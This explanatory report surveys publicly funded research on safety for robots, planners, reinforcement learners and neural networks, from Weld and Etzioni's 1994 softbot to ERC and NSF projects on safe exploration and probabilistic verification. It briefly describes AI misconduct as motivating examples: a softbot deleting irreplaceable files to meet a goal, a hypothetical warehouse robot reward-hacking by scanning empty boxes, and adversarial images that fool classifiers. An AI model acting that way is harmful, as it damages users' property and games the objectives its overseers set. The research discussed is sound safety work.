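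One early robotics award relaxed both of the first two assumptions. In 2012 the NSF funded Andrea Censi and Richard Murray at Caltech for software to detect faults in robots that work around people. According to the abstract on Neurotree, the software would start with no information about the robot's configuration and learn a model by observing the robot's signals. It would then look for departures from that model, so nobody had to list every fault beforehand. Possible causes included tampering and sabotage as well as broken hardware.

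### VeHICaL and the person at the wheel

VeHICaL (Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems) addressed all three assumptions. It received a Frontier award, the largest type in the cyber-physical systems programme. TerraSwarm Research Center's *TerraSwarm PIs Sanjit Seshia and Richard Murray Receive NSF "Frontier" Award* (2016) gives the total as $4.6 million over five years. Grantome, another site that copies grant records, lists $3.59 million for the University of California, Berkeley. A university record, *VeHICaL*, lists $500,000 for Cynthia Sturton's team at the University of North Carolina. That leaves about $500,000 for Caltech.

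The project's end date varies between records. CPS-VO's *VeHICaL* lists Caltech's award as running from September 2016 to August 2021. The Berkeley and North Carolina awards are recorded as ending in August 2022, and a later project poster, *VeHICaL* by Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, extends the period to August 2023. Sorting awards by closing year could therefore place the project before or after ChatGPT's release.

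In the abstract, the researchers promised "provable guarantees" for machines that work with human operators, mainly cars and drones. They planned to design the controller and the human interface together, and to set requirements for the whole system. These requirements would cover privacy and the rules for passing control between person and machine, as well as the usual correctness of the controller. The work had four parts: modelling; learning, verification and control; interfaces; and trials with semi-autonomous vehicles.

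A proof about such a system needs a model of the person. In a project overview, *VeHICaL*, Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues (2017) described a planner that modelled a nearby human driver as rational, choosing the actions that scored best on a reward function. The function combined three goals: staying in lane, keeping to the road and avoiding other vehicles. The researchers learned the weight of each goal from human driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people are trying to do from what they do. The planner chose the autonomous car's move first, on the assumption that the driver would respond in the best way, and replanned at every step.

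With this model, a car can change lanes into a gap because it predicts that the driver behind will slow down. The researchers called this assumption a simplification. It is risky because the driver may be looking at a phone. In another version, the car edges toward the next lane and uses the driver's response to estimate whether the driver is attentive. The car is rewarded both for progress toward its goal and for reducing its uncertainty about the driver.

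By 2019 the team had become more cautious about models of people. In an overview that year, Seshia and colleagues advised using them "not as Ground Truth, but to Inform Confidence in Predictions". The robot's model has a parameter, β, for how closely a person's actions match its predictions. If someone walking toward a door turns aside, the estimate of β falls, the predictions cover a wider range of movements, and the robot leaves more room. The safety guarantee becomes probabilistic, but it no longer depends on the person behaving as the designers expected.

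The team also found that people and engineers can disagree about what is safe. A robot that follows its computed safe set may pass so close to an obstacle that a supervisor thinks the robot hasn't detected it. The researchers learned each supervisor's idea of a safe distance and had the robot keep that distance. Supervisors then raised fewer false alarms about obstacles that the robot had detected.

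Researchers also used learning to produce specifications. In one example, a robot had to reach a yellow tile without touching a red one, and if it stepped on a blue tile, it had to visit a brown one before the yellow one. The researchers inferred rules like these from demonstrations, so an engineer did not have to write them all. CPS-VO's *VeHICaL* (2018) lists a publication on learning a reward function from people's preferences.

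The evidence that learned vision systems were safe came mostly from testing. Because such components are hard to specify, the Berkeley researchers specified how the whole vehicle should behave and searched for scenes in which it failed. One simulated scene had a broken-down car and traffic cones blocking the lane. The search can reveal failures that the designers did not think of, and the researchers used scenes like this one to retrain the vision system. But a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists, so this part of the project did not provide the guarantees described in the abstract. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme worked on the same problem.

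Other parts of the project dealt with the limits of safety guarantees on the road. Caltech's *VeHICaL* page lists work on "assume-guarantee" profiles, in which a vehicle's guaranteed behaviour depends on assumptions about other vehicles. An earlier poster by Seshia and colleagues describes a car that prompts its occupant for help when its perception is uncertain. The later poster lists methods for learning the conditions in which a system works properly and monitoring whether they still hold.

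## How did safety enter research on planning and reinforcement learning?

Control engineers usually know which controller they are checking. But a planning program chooses its own sequence of actions, and a learning program changes its behaviour with experience, so nobody can examine their behaviour beforehand. Researchers were describing this as a safety problem by 1994. By the late 2010s, public funders were supporting projects mainly about safe learning.

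### A planner that must not delete your files

A planning program is given a description of the world, a goal and a list of actions with their effects, and it searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) pointed out that such a program can do damage while following its instructions. In one of their examples, a user tells a software robot, or "softbot", to bring disk use below 90%, and it deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up. In another, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. Amodei and colleagues later called this kind of problem a negative side effect.

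The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. Weld and Etzioni wanted a version that a planner could check, so they defined two conditions that a user can add to any goal:

- dont-disturb(C): if C is true at the start, no action in the plan may make it false.
- restore(C): if C is true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the goal itself requires it to be false.

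Dont-disturb protects C after every action, while restore protects it only at the end.

Suppose the disk is 93% full and the largest file, paper.tex, is not on tape. The user has asked the softbot never to disturb the condition that each file is either on the disk or on tape, and to restore the condition that the backup log is compressed. The following plan satisfies both:

| Step | Where is paper.tex? | Is the log compressed? |
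|---|---|---|
| Start | Disk | Yes |
| Uncompress the log | Disk | No |
| Copy paper.tex to tape and record this in the log | Disk and tape | No |
| Delete paper.tex from the disk | Tape | No |
| Compress the log | Tape | Yes |

If the user had protected the log with dont-disturb instead, the plan would fail at its first action.

The planner finds the step of copying the file to tape by checking each action before adding it to the plan. Deleting paper.tex would break the first condition if the file is not on tape. When an action would break a condition, the planner has four options. It can ignore the conflict if the harmful effect was already true at the start. If the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, it can prevent those circumstances. It can also satisfy the condition in another way, or reject the action and look for a different one. Deletion always removes an existing file,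 so here the planner has to archive the file or leave it alone. The check is quick because its running time grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the condition.

Weld and Etzioni ranked dont-disturb above the user's goal and the goal above restore. The softbot should therefore refuse an order it can carry out only by deleting valuable files, but it may leave the log uncompressed if there is no other way to obey. Neither condition requires it to repair earlier damage. Dont-disturb conditions can therefore never contradict one another, since a plan with no actions satisfies all of them. Weld and Etzioni also considered agents that stop people from harming themselves, but guessed that users would find this "extremely annoying".

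These guarantees assume that the planner has all the relevant information about the world and that nothing else changes it. If a colleague erases the tape just before the softbot deletes paper.tex, no copy remains. Weld and Etzioni listed this assumption among their open problems. They had also considered scoring every state of the world and having the planner find the best plan, but in the worst case it would have to examine every possible plan. They instead accepted any plan that achieved the goal within the constraints.

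Weld and Etzioni acknowledged three grants from the NSF, two from the Office of Naval Research, and a University of Washington fund for this work. The grants were probably not for safety research. The government was apparently supporting two promising young scientists, who then chose to write about harm. Weld's AI2 biography, *Daniel S. Weld*, lists an NSF Presidential Young Investigator award in 1989 and a Navy award for young investigators in 1990, and Etzioni's CV lists NSF awards for new researchers in 1992 and 1993. Those years match the numbers of four of the five grants. Three of the five also supported the general development of the softbot.

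### Learning among safe choices

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and it tries to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Researchers usually model the surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state.

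Weld and Etzioni's planner was given the effects of every action. A learning agent may have to learn them by exploring, and it might learn that an action is harmful only by taking it. NSF was funding work on this problem by 1995. The abstract of an award that ran until 1998, reproduced in Neurotree's *Andrew G. Barto*, describes Roderic Grupen and Andrew Barto's plan to structure a robot's exploration "to avoid irrelevant or unsafe alternatives". The robot would learn only how to combine a small set of well-designed controllers.

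Perkins and Barto (2002) developed a similar idea, with proofs, in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to show that a system is stable, assigns a number to every state, as a barrier certificate does. The number has to keep falling as the system moves, like the height of a ball rolling downhill. Perkins and Barto gave the agent only actions that lower this number by at least a fixed amount. They proved that the system then reaches its target within a known number of steps, whatever the agent chooses. If the number starts at 10 and every action lowers it by at least 0.5, the system arrives within 20 steps, even if the agent has learned nothing. Along the way it never enters a state with a value above 10, so designers can treat those states as unsafe.

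A second theorem covers systems with random disturbances. If the function has an upper limit and always has at least some minimum chance of falling by a sufficient amount, the system eventually reaches the target with probability 1, but there is no guaranteed deadline.

Perkins and Barto tested the approach on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it upright directly, so an agent must swing it back and forth to build up energy. In the most restricted version, the agent could choose only between two controllers that always add energy. The other versions gave it progressively less help from the theory. They ran each version 25 times, for 20,000 trials.

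| What the agent could use | Success in first 10 tests | Mean length of first 10 tests | Mean length of last 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two energy-adding controllers | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s |
| Those two, plus constant torque in either direction | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s |
| Constant torque only | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant torque and a balancing controller, without the energy-based target | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s |

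The restricted agent worked from the start but ended up about 12% slower than the least restricted one. The restriction ruled out pushing against the pendulum's motion to turn it round quickly, which is sometimes part of the best way to swing it. Offering the agent good controllers was not enough, because in the second version it could ignore them, and some tests ran out of time. With a simulated robot arm, the restriction made little difference to the average result after long training, but the worst test without it incurred a penalty about 100 times as large as the worst test with it.

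Much of this evidence concerns reliability more than preventing harm. Perkins and Barto treated a limit on the pendulum's energy as a safety constraint, because too much energy might damage the equipment or cause dangerously fast motion. But the first three versions all stayed within that limit, so the differences between them in the table come from how dependably the agent reached its goal. The method also needs a Lyapunov function, which usually requires knowing how the system behaves. Perkins and Barto acknowledged that with such knowledge an agent can learn in a simulator, where mistakes are harmless. They conjectured that the approach would extend to an agent facing an unknown system from a known family.

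Two NSF awards contributed to the work. Neurotree lists one, from 2000 to 2002, as "Lyapunov Methods For Reinforcement Learning", but has no abstract for it. The title names a technique rather than a danger. *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto, 2000) had also presented an early version of the work as a way to improve reliability and performance. The word "safe" first appeared in the title of the research after the award had begun, so searching award titles for "safety" would miss one of the earliest grants for safe reinforcement learning.

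### Being able to get home

A robot exploring a canyon can drive down a slope too steep to climb again, and a helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot try again. Most exploration algorithms ignore these risks because they assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, a condition called ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems would break before they had explored much.

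They defined safety as the agent's ability to return to its starting point. A policy is safe at level δ if, whenever somebody recalls the agent, it can get back with probability at least δ. At δ = 0.9, the designers accept at most a 10% chance that the agent will be stranded.

Safety depends on what the agent does next, so a list of forbidden states, though simpler, would not be enough. Moldovan and Abbeel gave an example in which the same state and action belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one. Knowing that a way back exists is also not enough. If one of two paths leads home, the other is fatal, and each is equally likely to be the right one, the agent has only a 50% chance of choosing the way back. The definition therefore requires a single return policy that works well enough across all the possibilities.

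Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every case efficiently. Their proof translates a standard class of logic puzzles into exploration problems. They then found a stricter test that is practical to compute. It replaces the uncertain world with an average one and subtracts a penalty wherever the outcome of a move is uncertain. They proved that the result never overstates the agent's chance of getting home, so every policy that passes is safe, though some safe policies fail. In one small example, the method estimated the risk of being stranded at twice its real value of 20%.

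The agent first calculates the best way home from every state. Then it looks for the most informative exploration policy that keeps the estimated chance of return above a threshold, δ. It repeats both steps after every move.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested this in simulation, using height data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. They measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain had fallen after 15,000 steps.

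| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. The other rovers explored more when they were allowed to take more risk. A simpler method that used the average terrain without the penalty did as badly as the rover with no requirement, even with a 98% safety requirement. The results come from one map and a height model that ignored hazards such as soft sand, but they show that safety and learning need not conflict when a single mistake can end the experiment.

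Funding came from NSF, the US Army, Intel and the Sloan Foundation. The NSF award was part of the cyber-physical systems programme. Its abstract (Abbeel, 2011, *Learning for Control of Synthetic and Cyborg Insects in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*) gives the aim as operating artificial insects, and living ones with electronic controls, in places such as collapsed buildings. The researchers wanted the machines to learn from very few real-world trials, which naturally led to an interest in safe exploration, but the abstract does not name safe exploration as an aim. The only danger it mentions is the risk to human rescuers, whom the robots would replace.

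### A limit on expected cost

The second stage of Moldovan and Abbeel's method is a constrained Markov decision process. In this formulation, each action can have a cost as well as a reward, and the agent looks for a policy that will

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d.

Here r is the reward at each step, c is the cost, d is the limit the designers set, and E means the expected value, or average over many attempts. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) combined this formulation with a new Lyapunov method to try to keep an agent safe during and after training.

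For example, a warehouse robot can take a fast route, worth a reward of 10, or a slow route, worth 6. The chance of a collision is 5% on the fast route and 1% on the slow one, and the limit is an average of 0.02 collisions per trip. The best policy is to take the fast route on a random quarter of trips, which gives an average of exactly 0.02 collisions and a reward of 7. This meets the limit, but the risk on each fast trip is still 5%, and the slow trips don't protect someone who is walking along the fast route when the robot takes it.

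Moldovan and Abbeel encountered the same randomness, which sometimes made their exploring agents wander. When the solution gave several possible actions, they had the agent take the safest one.

The designers could instead subtract a penalty for each collision from the reward. With a penalty of 100, the two routes are equally good, since 10 − 5 and 6 − 1 are both 5. With a slightly smaller penalty, the robot always takes the fast route, and with a slightly larger one, it always takes the slow route. A limit on collisions is easier to explain to a warehouse manager, who may know how many collisions are tolerable but not how much reward to subtract for each one.

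### Trying only what looks safe at its worst

An expected-cost limit alone doesn't determine what an agent should do when it knows little about the cost. Safe Bayesian optimisation was designed for this situation. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best settings of a system when each test is slow or expensive. It often uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and a measure of uncertainty for untried settings. The safe version lets the agent try a setting only if a pessimistic estimate of its safety is above a threshold.

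Suppose that higher scores are safer and that an agent may try an action only if its pessimistic estimate, the mean minus two standard deviations, meets a threshold of 2.5. Two actions both have a mean score of 5, so an agent that looked only at the means would treat them the same. The first has a standard deviation of 1, so its pessimistic estimate is 5 − 2 × 1 = 3, and the agent may try it. The second has a standard deviation of 2, so its estimate is 5 − 2 × 2 = 1, and the agent may not. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the true score is below the threshold is about 0.6% for the first action and 11% for the second.

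The second action may become available later. If the two actions are similar, the agent also learns about the second by testing the first. If the second action's standard deviation falls to 1.2 and its mean stays at 5, its pessimistic estimate rises to 2.6 and it passes. This way, the agent gradually expands the set of actions it considers safe.

The method needs at least one safe action to begin with, and its guarantee depends on similar settings having similar results. That assumption could fail for an engine that runs smoothly at one speed but shakes itself apart at a slightly higher one.

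*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends the method from separate tests to sequences of actions, in which each action affects what the agent can do next. The algorithm, SafeMDP, combines the pessimistic rule with Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent be able to return. It offers similar guarantees with less computation, but only for worlds with a finite number of states and predictable moves. The test again used a rover on an unknown map.

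### Three awards for safe learning

The ERC's RADDICS project, which began in 2019 with about €2 million, grew directly out of safe Bayesian optimisation. The researchers noted in their abstract, available in CORDIS's *Taking reinforcement learning to a whole new level*, that reinforcement learning had mostly succeeded in games such as Go, where an agent can play as often as it likes. Real machines rarely have accurate simulators, and exploration on them is "a highly dangerous proposition". The existing method could keep an agent out of unsafe states with high probability, but it required simple models, tasks that restart after each attempt, and a safe policy to start from. The researchers proposed to address all three limitations and to test the results on robots, solar power plants and a free electron laser, which produces intense pulses of light from a beam of electrons.

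Since the ERC sets no themes, the applicants themselves chose to present unsafe exploration as the problem, and reviewers considered it worth funding.

The project's last periodic report, CORDIS's *Reliable Data-Driven Decision Making in Cyber-Physical Systems*, covers July 2023 to June 2024. The researchers had developed a version of safe Bayesian optimisation that can adjust many settings at once. They used it to tune SwissFEL, a free electron laser at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, and reported "considerable performance improvements" over earlier work but gave no figure. They had also extended SafeMDP so that the agent expands its safe set towards its goal instead of mapping everything it safely can. Another algorithm, H-UCRL, brought confidence estimates to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. The general approach was to act safely under every model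 of the world that the data had not ruled out. The report mentions robots but not the solar plants.

The Norwegian project SARLEM started from the problem that companies want certificates for the automated decisions in their products, which are hard to provide when those products use neural networks. In their summary for the Research Council of Norway, researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology wrote that deploying reinforcement learning "is problematic whenever safety requirements and liabilities are at stake". They proposed combining it with model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model to predict the effects of possible actions, chooses the best sequence, carries out the first step, then plans again. Engineers can write safety limits directly into the planning problem, while learning improves the decisions. The partners were DNV GL, which certifies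 ships, and Kongsberg Maritime, which makes equipment for them. By the time of the summary, the team had methods for producing safety certificates and for controlling smart buildings and autonomous robots.

DEUCE, another ERC project, straddles the release of ChatGPT. The Dutch software engineering association VERSEN announced Nils Jansen's €1.5 million grant in *ERC Starting Grant for Nils Jansen* (2022) on 15 December 2022, about two weeks after the release. The first reporting period began on 1 January 2023, so a database search by start date would place DEUCE after ChatGPT, although Jansen had applied under the 2022 call.

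CORDIS's *Verification mechanisms for reinforcement learning* says in its abstract that the danger is that reinforcement learning "generally lacks mechanisms to constantly ensure correct behavior". It proposes model checking, which examines every state a model of the system can reach. This is difficult for learning agents because the number of states can be enormous, quantities such as speed vary continuously, and nobody knows the world exactly. In the United States, NuSCI, a research group at SRI, described the same obstacle in an NSF-supported project on machines that adapt to data. Formal guarantees of safety are hard to establish for these machines because they keep changing.

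DEUCE also provides a small test of whether wording changed after 2022. Its first report, CORDIS's *Data-Driven Verification and Learning Under Uncertainty*, covers the period to June 2025 and begins by describing AI as a disruptive force in society and safe AI as "one of the main goals our scientific community needs to achieve". Neither statement is in the original abstract. The three technical challenges that follow are almost identical to the original ones, so the presentation changed much more than the plan. ChatGPT cannot explain all of the change, because VERSEN was already describing the project in terms of the "safety of AI systems in general" in December 2022. The project's results include agents that learn safely from camera images, and agents that use an expensive sensor when they are too uncertain to act safely.

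### Safety as a condition for deployment

Safety was a central research problem in all three projects, but the researchers mostly wanted to solve it so that people could use reinforcement learning. DEUCE's abstract ends with the aim of moving verification "towards real-world deployment of reinforcement learning", and SARLEM's researchers wanted to overcome industry's reluctance. The RADDICS team wanted the reliability that real applications require. Weld and Etzioni made a similar argument in 1994, warning that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way to make them safe.

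A proof that a robot will stay out of unsafe states is just as valid and useful whether the researcher hoped to protect people or to sell robots, but the motive may affect which hazards get attention. A company has an obvious reason to pay for research on failures that would damage its product or make it liable, and less reason to study harms that fall on outsiders and are hard to trace.

The examples in the research fit this concern, since the damage is often to the machine itself: a pendulum's equipment, a crashed helicopter, a rover in a crater. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a robot that irrevocably harms its own hardware. Weld and Etzioni's examples involved other people's files and a public road, and their first question was how to formalise the notion of harm. Much of the later research starts with harm already defined as a cost,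 a threshold or a set of unsafe states.

Such an answer can leave out a lot, as the warehouse robot shows. A cost of 1 per collision treats hitting a shelf and hitting a worker as equally bad, and it assigns no cost to a near miss. If the collision sensor cannot detect a light blow to someone's foot, the robot may learn that the route past the workers' lockers has no cost. Even a perfect sensor would not prevent reward hacking, since the robot could earn its 10 points by scanning empty boxes while staying within the collision limit.

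## How did verification funding move from software to autonomous agents and neural networks?

Around 1990, governments in Britain and elsewhere in Europe funded research on computer programs whose faults could injure people. Public funders later supported some of the same mathematical methods for robots and for neural networks, which are programs made of many simple numerical units that adjust during training. One research group at Oxford and one at Liverpool illustrate the change. Each kept its main funder and most of its methods but proposed to verify different systems over time.

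### Railways, gas burners and a nuclear reactor

In June 1990 a British government committee opened a consultation called SafeIT on the safety of computer-controlled systems. A trade minister told Parliament that the government wanted standards for all systems in which a software failure "might endanger the safety of people or property" (Hansard, *safety critical software*, 1990). The trade department then offered £9 million for work on safety-critical systems, and the Science and Engineering Research Council, EPSRC's predecessor, offered £3 million, according to *Contemporary Systems and Cybernetics* (1991). Applicants needed at least three independent partners, two of them from industry. The Centre for Software Reliability's *DATUM* describes one award of £477,000 for research on how to combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use.

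The European Community's information technology programme, ESPRIT, funded a more mathematical project, Provably Correct Systems (ProCoS), from May 1989. Researchers in Texas had already proved that a program kept its meaning at every stage of translation from a high-level programming language down to hardware, but they relied on theorem-proving software that nobody had formally verified. Bowen, Fränzle and colleagues (2026) recall in *Experiences from the European ProCoS Projects* that the ProCoS researchers wanted to prove all the relevant layers mathematically. According to CORDIS, the project's case studies included autopilots, gas burners and railway systems. The researchers also developed a logic for requirements about time, such as a rule that a gas valve may be open without a flame for at most four seconds in any minute.

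Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor showed how expensive it could be to add proofs after the code was written. Westinghouse, an American company, had written about 100,000 lines of code for the reactor's protection system without a formal specification, and the British regulator insisted on formal verification. Jones and Thomas report in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020) that the work took from 1989 to 1993, involved more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million, largely because the team had to translate the specification documents into mathematics by hand. The cost was more than half the budget of the whole British research programme. Jones and Thomas, who support formal methods, add that showing that a specification meets its users' needs is still "a huge challenge".

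### Checking every path

Model checking automates part of this work. An engineer gives the model checker a description of a system and a property the system should have. The checker explores every reachable state and either confirms the property or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to a violation. Oxford University's *Veriware* mentions that engineers had used the technique to find errors in Windows device drivers and to prove that certain problems could not arise in the software of Airbus jets.

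Suppose a glucose monitor sends an alarm to a patient's phone over a wireless link, making up to three attempts if messages get lost. An engineer uses a model checker to find out whether the alarm can ever fail to arrive. The model checker finds that it can, if all three messages get lost. This is correct but not very helpful, since no wireless link is perfect.

Probabilistic model checking, also called quantitative verification, assigns probabilities to steps that depend on chance. If a monitor tries up to three times to send an alarm, stopping when a message gets through, and each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, the alarm fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The monitor sends 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11 messages on average. An engineer can use these results to check a requirement such as "the alarm fails less than once in 500 times". If some steps depend on a choice instead,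 such as whether a nearby device transmits at the same moment, the checker calculates the worst case over all possible choices.

The guarantee holds only for the model and the numbers assumed in it. If the patient goes into a basement where the link loses 20% of messages, the alarm fails eight times in 1,000, and the monitor no longer meets the requirement. The calculation also assumes that losses are independent, but whatever blocked the first message may well block the next two. Models also grow quickly as devices are added, and ten household devices with five states each have almost ten million combinations of states.

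### Two grants to one researcher

Marta Kwiatkowska, an Oxford computer scientist who specialises in probabilistic model checking, has held two ERC Advanced Grants, which fund established researchers. VERIWARE ran from 2010 to 2016 and was worth just over €2 million. FUN2MODEL, from the 2018 call, was worth €2.4 million, according to Oxford University's *Marta Kwiatkowska has been awarded a five year 2.4m euro ERC Advanced*. Kwiatkowska was not responding to a themed call, so the abstracts in CORDIS's records for the two projects show how her own description of the problem changed in nine years.

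| | VERIWARE (2009 call) | FUN2MODEL (2018 call) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "Everyware": networked devices with sensors and embedded software, which people use for services such as banking and healthcare | Autonomous agents that make complex decisions based on machine learning |
| Hazard | An uncertain environment and limited resources | Neural networks that are unstable and hard to inspect |
| Method | Probabilistic verification, extended with continuous physics, game theory, planning and machine learning | New probabilistic verification, with games and Bayesian methods, which revise probabilities as evidence arrives |
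| Promised benefit | Verification that can cope with everyware | Guarantees of safety, robustness and fairness, and progress towards "provably robust and beneficial AI" |

Both abstracts mention machine learning. In 2009 Kwiatkowska proposed using it to help verify systems while they were running, but by 2018 machine learning itself needed to be verified.

The 2009 abstract refers to "predictability and robustness" but does not use the word "safety". Safety became prominent before the second grant, though. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* for VERIWARE opens with a family that has a robotic assistant, a self-driving car and a daughter with a pacemaker, followed by the question "But are we safe?" The researchers cited an incident involving Tesla's Autopilot and recalls of pacemakers. The audience may explain some of the difference, since researchers write final summaries for the public and proposals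 for expert reviewers.

In the same summary, the researchers used "safety" as a safety engineer would. One of their example properties, that a smartphone "will never execute an illegal operation", is a safety property in Lamport's sense, but they labelled it "reliability". Their example of safety was that an alarm for dangerous air pollution should have a tolerably low probability of failing.

Kwiatkowska did not define "beneficial" in the 2018 abstract. In a later report, the team wrote of "provably beneficial collaborations between human and artificial agents", which suggests the fairly narrow meaning that robots should work well with the people around them. The team also wanted to account for people's preferences and goals, which brings the project closer to alignment than anything in VERIWARE.

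The second grant was less than a fifth larger than the first, before adjusting for inflation, so in this case a similar amount of money went to a different problem. One researcher's career cannot show how many others made the same move.

### From pacemakers to games with neural networks

VERIWARE produced software in three areas. PRISM-games extended PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to systems in which several parties have conflicting goals, such as households sharing an electricity grid. HeartVerify connected pacemaker software to a model of an individual patient's heart so that an engineer could check the two together. HeartVerify could also choose the pacemaker's timing delays to save energy or improve blood flow without breaking a safety requirement. The third set of tools verified systems while they were running and reused earlier results after each change instead of starting again,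 which a device that keeps adapting would need.

The properties were often conditional. One required a patient's blood glucose to return to normal within three hours, provided that the wireless link did not fail more often than specified. A doctor who missed that condition would expect too much of the device.

FUN2MODEL built on some of these tools. According to CORDIS's *From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning*, by March 2024 PRISM-games could find Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. The researchers had also extended the models to agents that perceive the world through neural networks. In a separate experiment, people played a standard trust game against a bot that used the team's model of human reasoning.

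Much of the other work concerned neural networks themselves. The team computed guarantees that small changes to an input would not alter a network's answer, and applied them to safety, fairness and language processing. They also studied when a program can efficiently learn to resist such changes, and looked for positive results by limiting the attacker's power and making assumptions about the data. They planned to focus more on perception, human reasoning and trust between people and robots. Work on making systems "robust" therefore seems to have been further along than work on making them "beneficial".

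### Proving that a neural network's answer is stable

A small, deliberate change to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it, often with high confidence. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The FUN2MODEL team gave the example of a traffic sign that a network misread after a minor change. Testing cannot rule out such failures, because slight changes to the pixels can produce more pictures than anyone could test.

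Robustness verification covers all of them at once. For a network f, an input x and a small distance ε, the aim is to prove that

f(x′) is acceptable for every x′ with |x′ − x| ≤ ε.

For a picture, x is a list of pixel values, and the condition often means that no pixel changes by more than ε. "Acceptable" usually means that the network gives the same answer as for x.

Interval propagation is one of the simplest methods. Take a single unit that doubles its input, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. Its output is ReLU(2x − 1), where ReLU ("rectified linear unit") is the name of the last operation. Suppose the input is 1 and may vary by 0.1 in either direction:

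1. The input x lies between 0.9 and 1.1.
2. So 2x lies between 1.8 and 2.2.
3. So 2x − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
4. These values are all positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

If any output above 0.5 is acceptable, the proof is complete. It covers infinitely many inputs in only a few lines of arithmetic. For a whole network, the verifier repeats these steps layer by layer.

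However, the intervals can become too wide. Suppose a second unit computes ReLU(x), which lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next layer subtracts twice the second unit's output from the first's. The true result is always (2x − 1) − 2x = −1. But interval propagation treats the two outputs as independent and gives a range from 0.8 − 2.2 = −1.4 to 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6. If the result has to stay below −0.8, the network meets the requirement, but interval propagation cannot prove it.

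Convex relaxation, the approach used in FUN2MODEL, can reduce this problem by bounding each unit with straight lines that preserve how its output depends on the input. In this example the lines are exact, and the result is −1. They are approximate only when the number going into ReLU could be either negative or positive. ReLU is flat up to 0 and then rises, so if the incoming number z lies between −1 and 1, the tightest straight line above the function is (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the upper bound is 0.5. The verifier can remove this error by treating negative and positive values as separate cases, but each such unit doubles the number of cases, and 20 units give more than a million.

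The FUN2MODEL researchers also worked backwards, from acceptable outputs to the inputs that produce them. If the first unit's output has to be at least 1, its input must be too, so exactly half of the range from 0.9 to 1.1 is acceptable. An ordinary robustness check would only show that the requirement fails. For large networks, the backward method finds a set of inputs that certainly give acceptable outputs, though it may miss others. An engineer can stop the calculation early and still have a valid, if cautious, answer.

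A robustness proof covers one input and small changes to it. If an engineer proves that a network recognises a particular photograph of a stop sign even when every pixel changes by up to 1%, any other photograph needs its own proof. Snow or a sticker changes some pixels by far more than 1%, so neither proof would cover them. Raising the limit, ε, would include more such changes, but it might also include images that should get a different answer, such as a 30 speed-limit sign altered to read 80.

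A stable answer can also be wrong. If the network mistakes the stop sign for a speed limit sign, a proof of robustness guarantees that it makes the same mistake for every similar picture. A network that answers "pedestrian" whatever it sees is perfectly robust, much as Lampson's program that does nothing meets every safety specification. Even a correct answer doesn't ensure that the car brakes in time. Kwiatkowska acknowledged in the 2018 abstract that existing work on robustness dealt only with simple properties and perception, while agents that work with people also need models of decision making and control.

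### Verifying a choice instead of its outcome

Michael Fisher's group at the University of Liverpool had been working on the decisions of autonomous systems since 2006, when EPSRC funded the group's project on model checking agent programs. These agents follow rules that a programmer writes in terms of beliefs (statements the program has stored about the world), goals and intentions. They do not learn by trial and error. The project's abstract in UKRI's database is entirely about programming languages and software tools.

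Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, argued against trying to show that such an agent is safe by verifying it together with its surroundings. Nobody can model the real world completely, and a proof that appears to cover it depends on assumptions in the model that even its builders may overlook. The agent also often replaces a pilot or operator, so it matters whether it would make the same decisions as a person with the same information.

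They therefore changed the property. In their notation, □ means "at all future moments" and B means "the agent believes". The usual safety property is

□ ¬bad,

or "nothing bad ever happens". They replaced it with

□ B ¬bad,

which they explained as the agent never believing that something bad happens. Read literally, the formula is a little stronger and requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening. In both versions, the guarantee is about the agent's decisions and beliefs rather than their effects.

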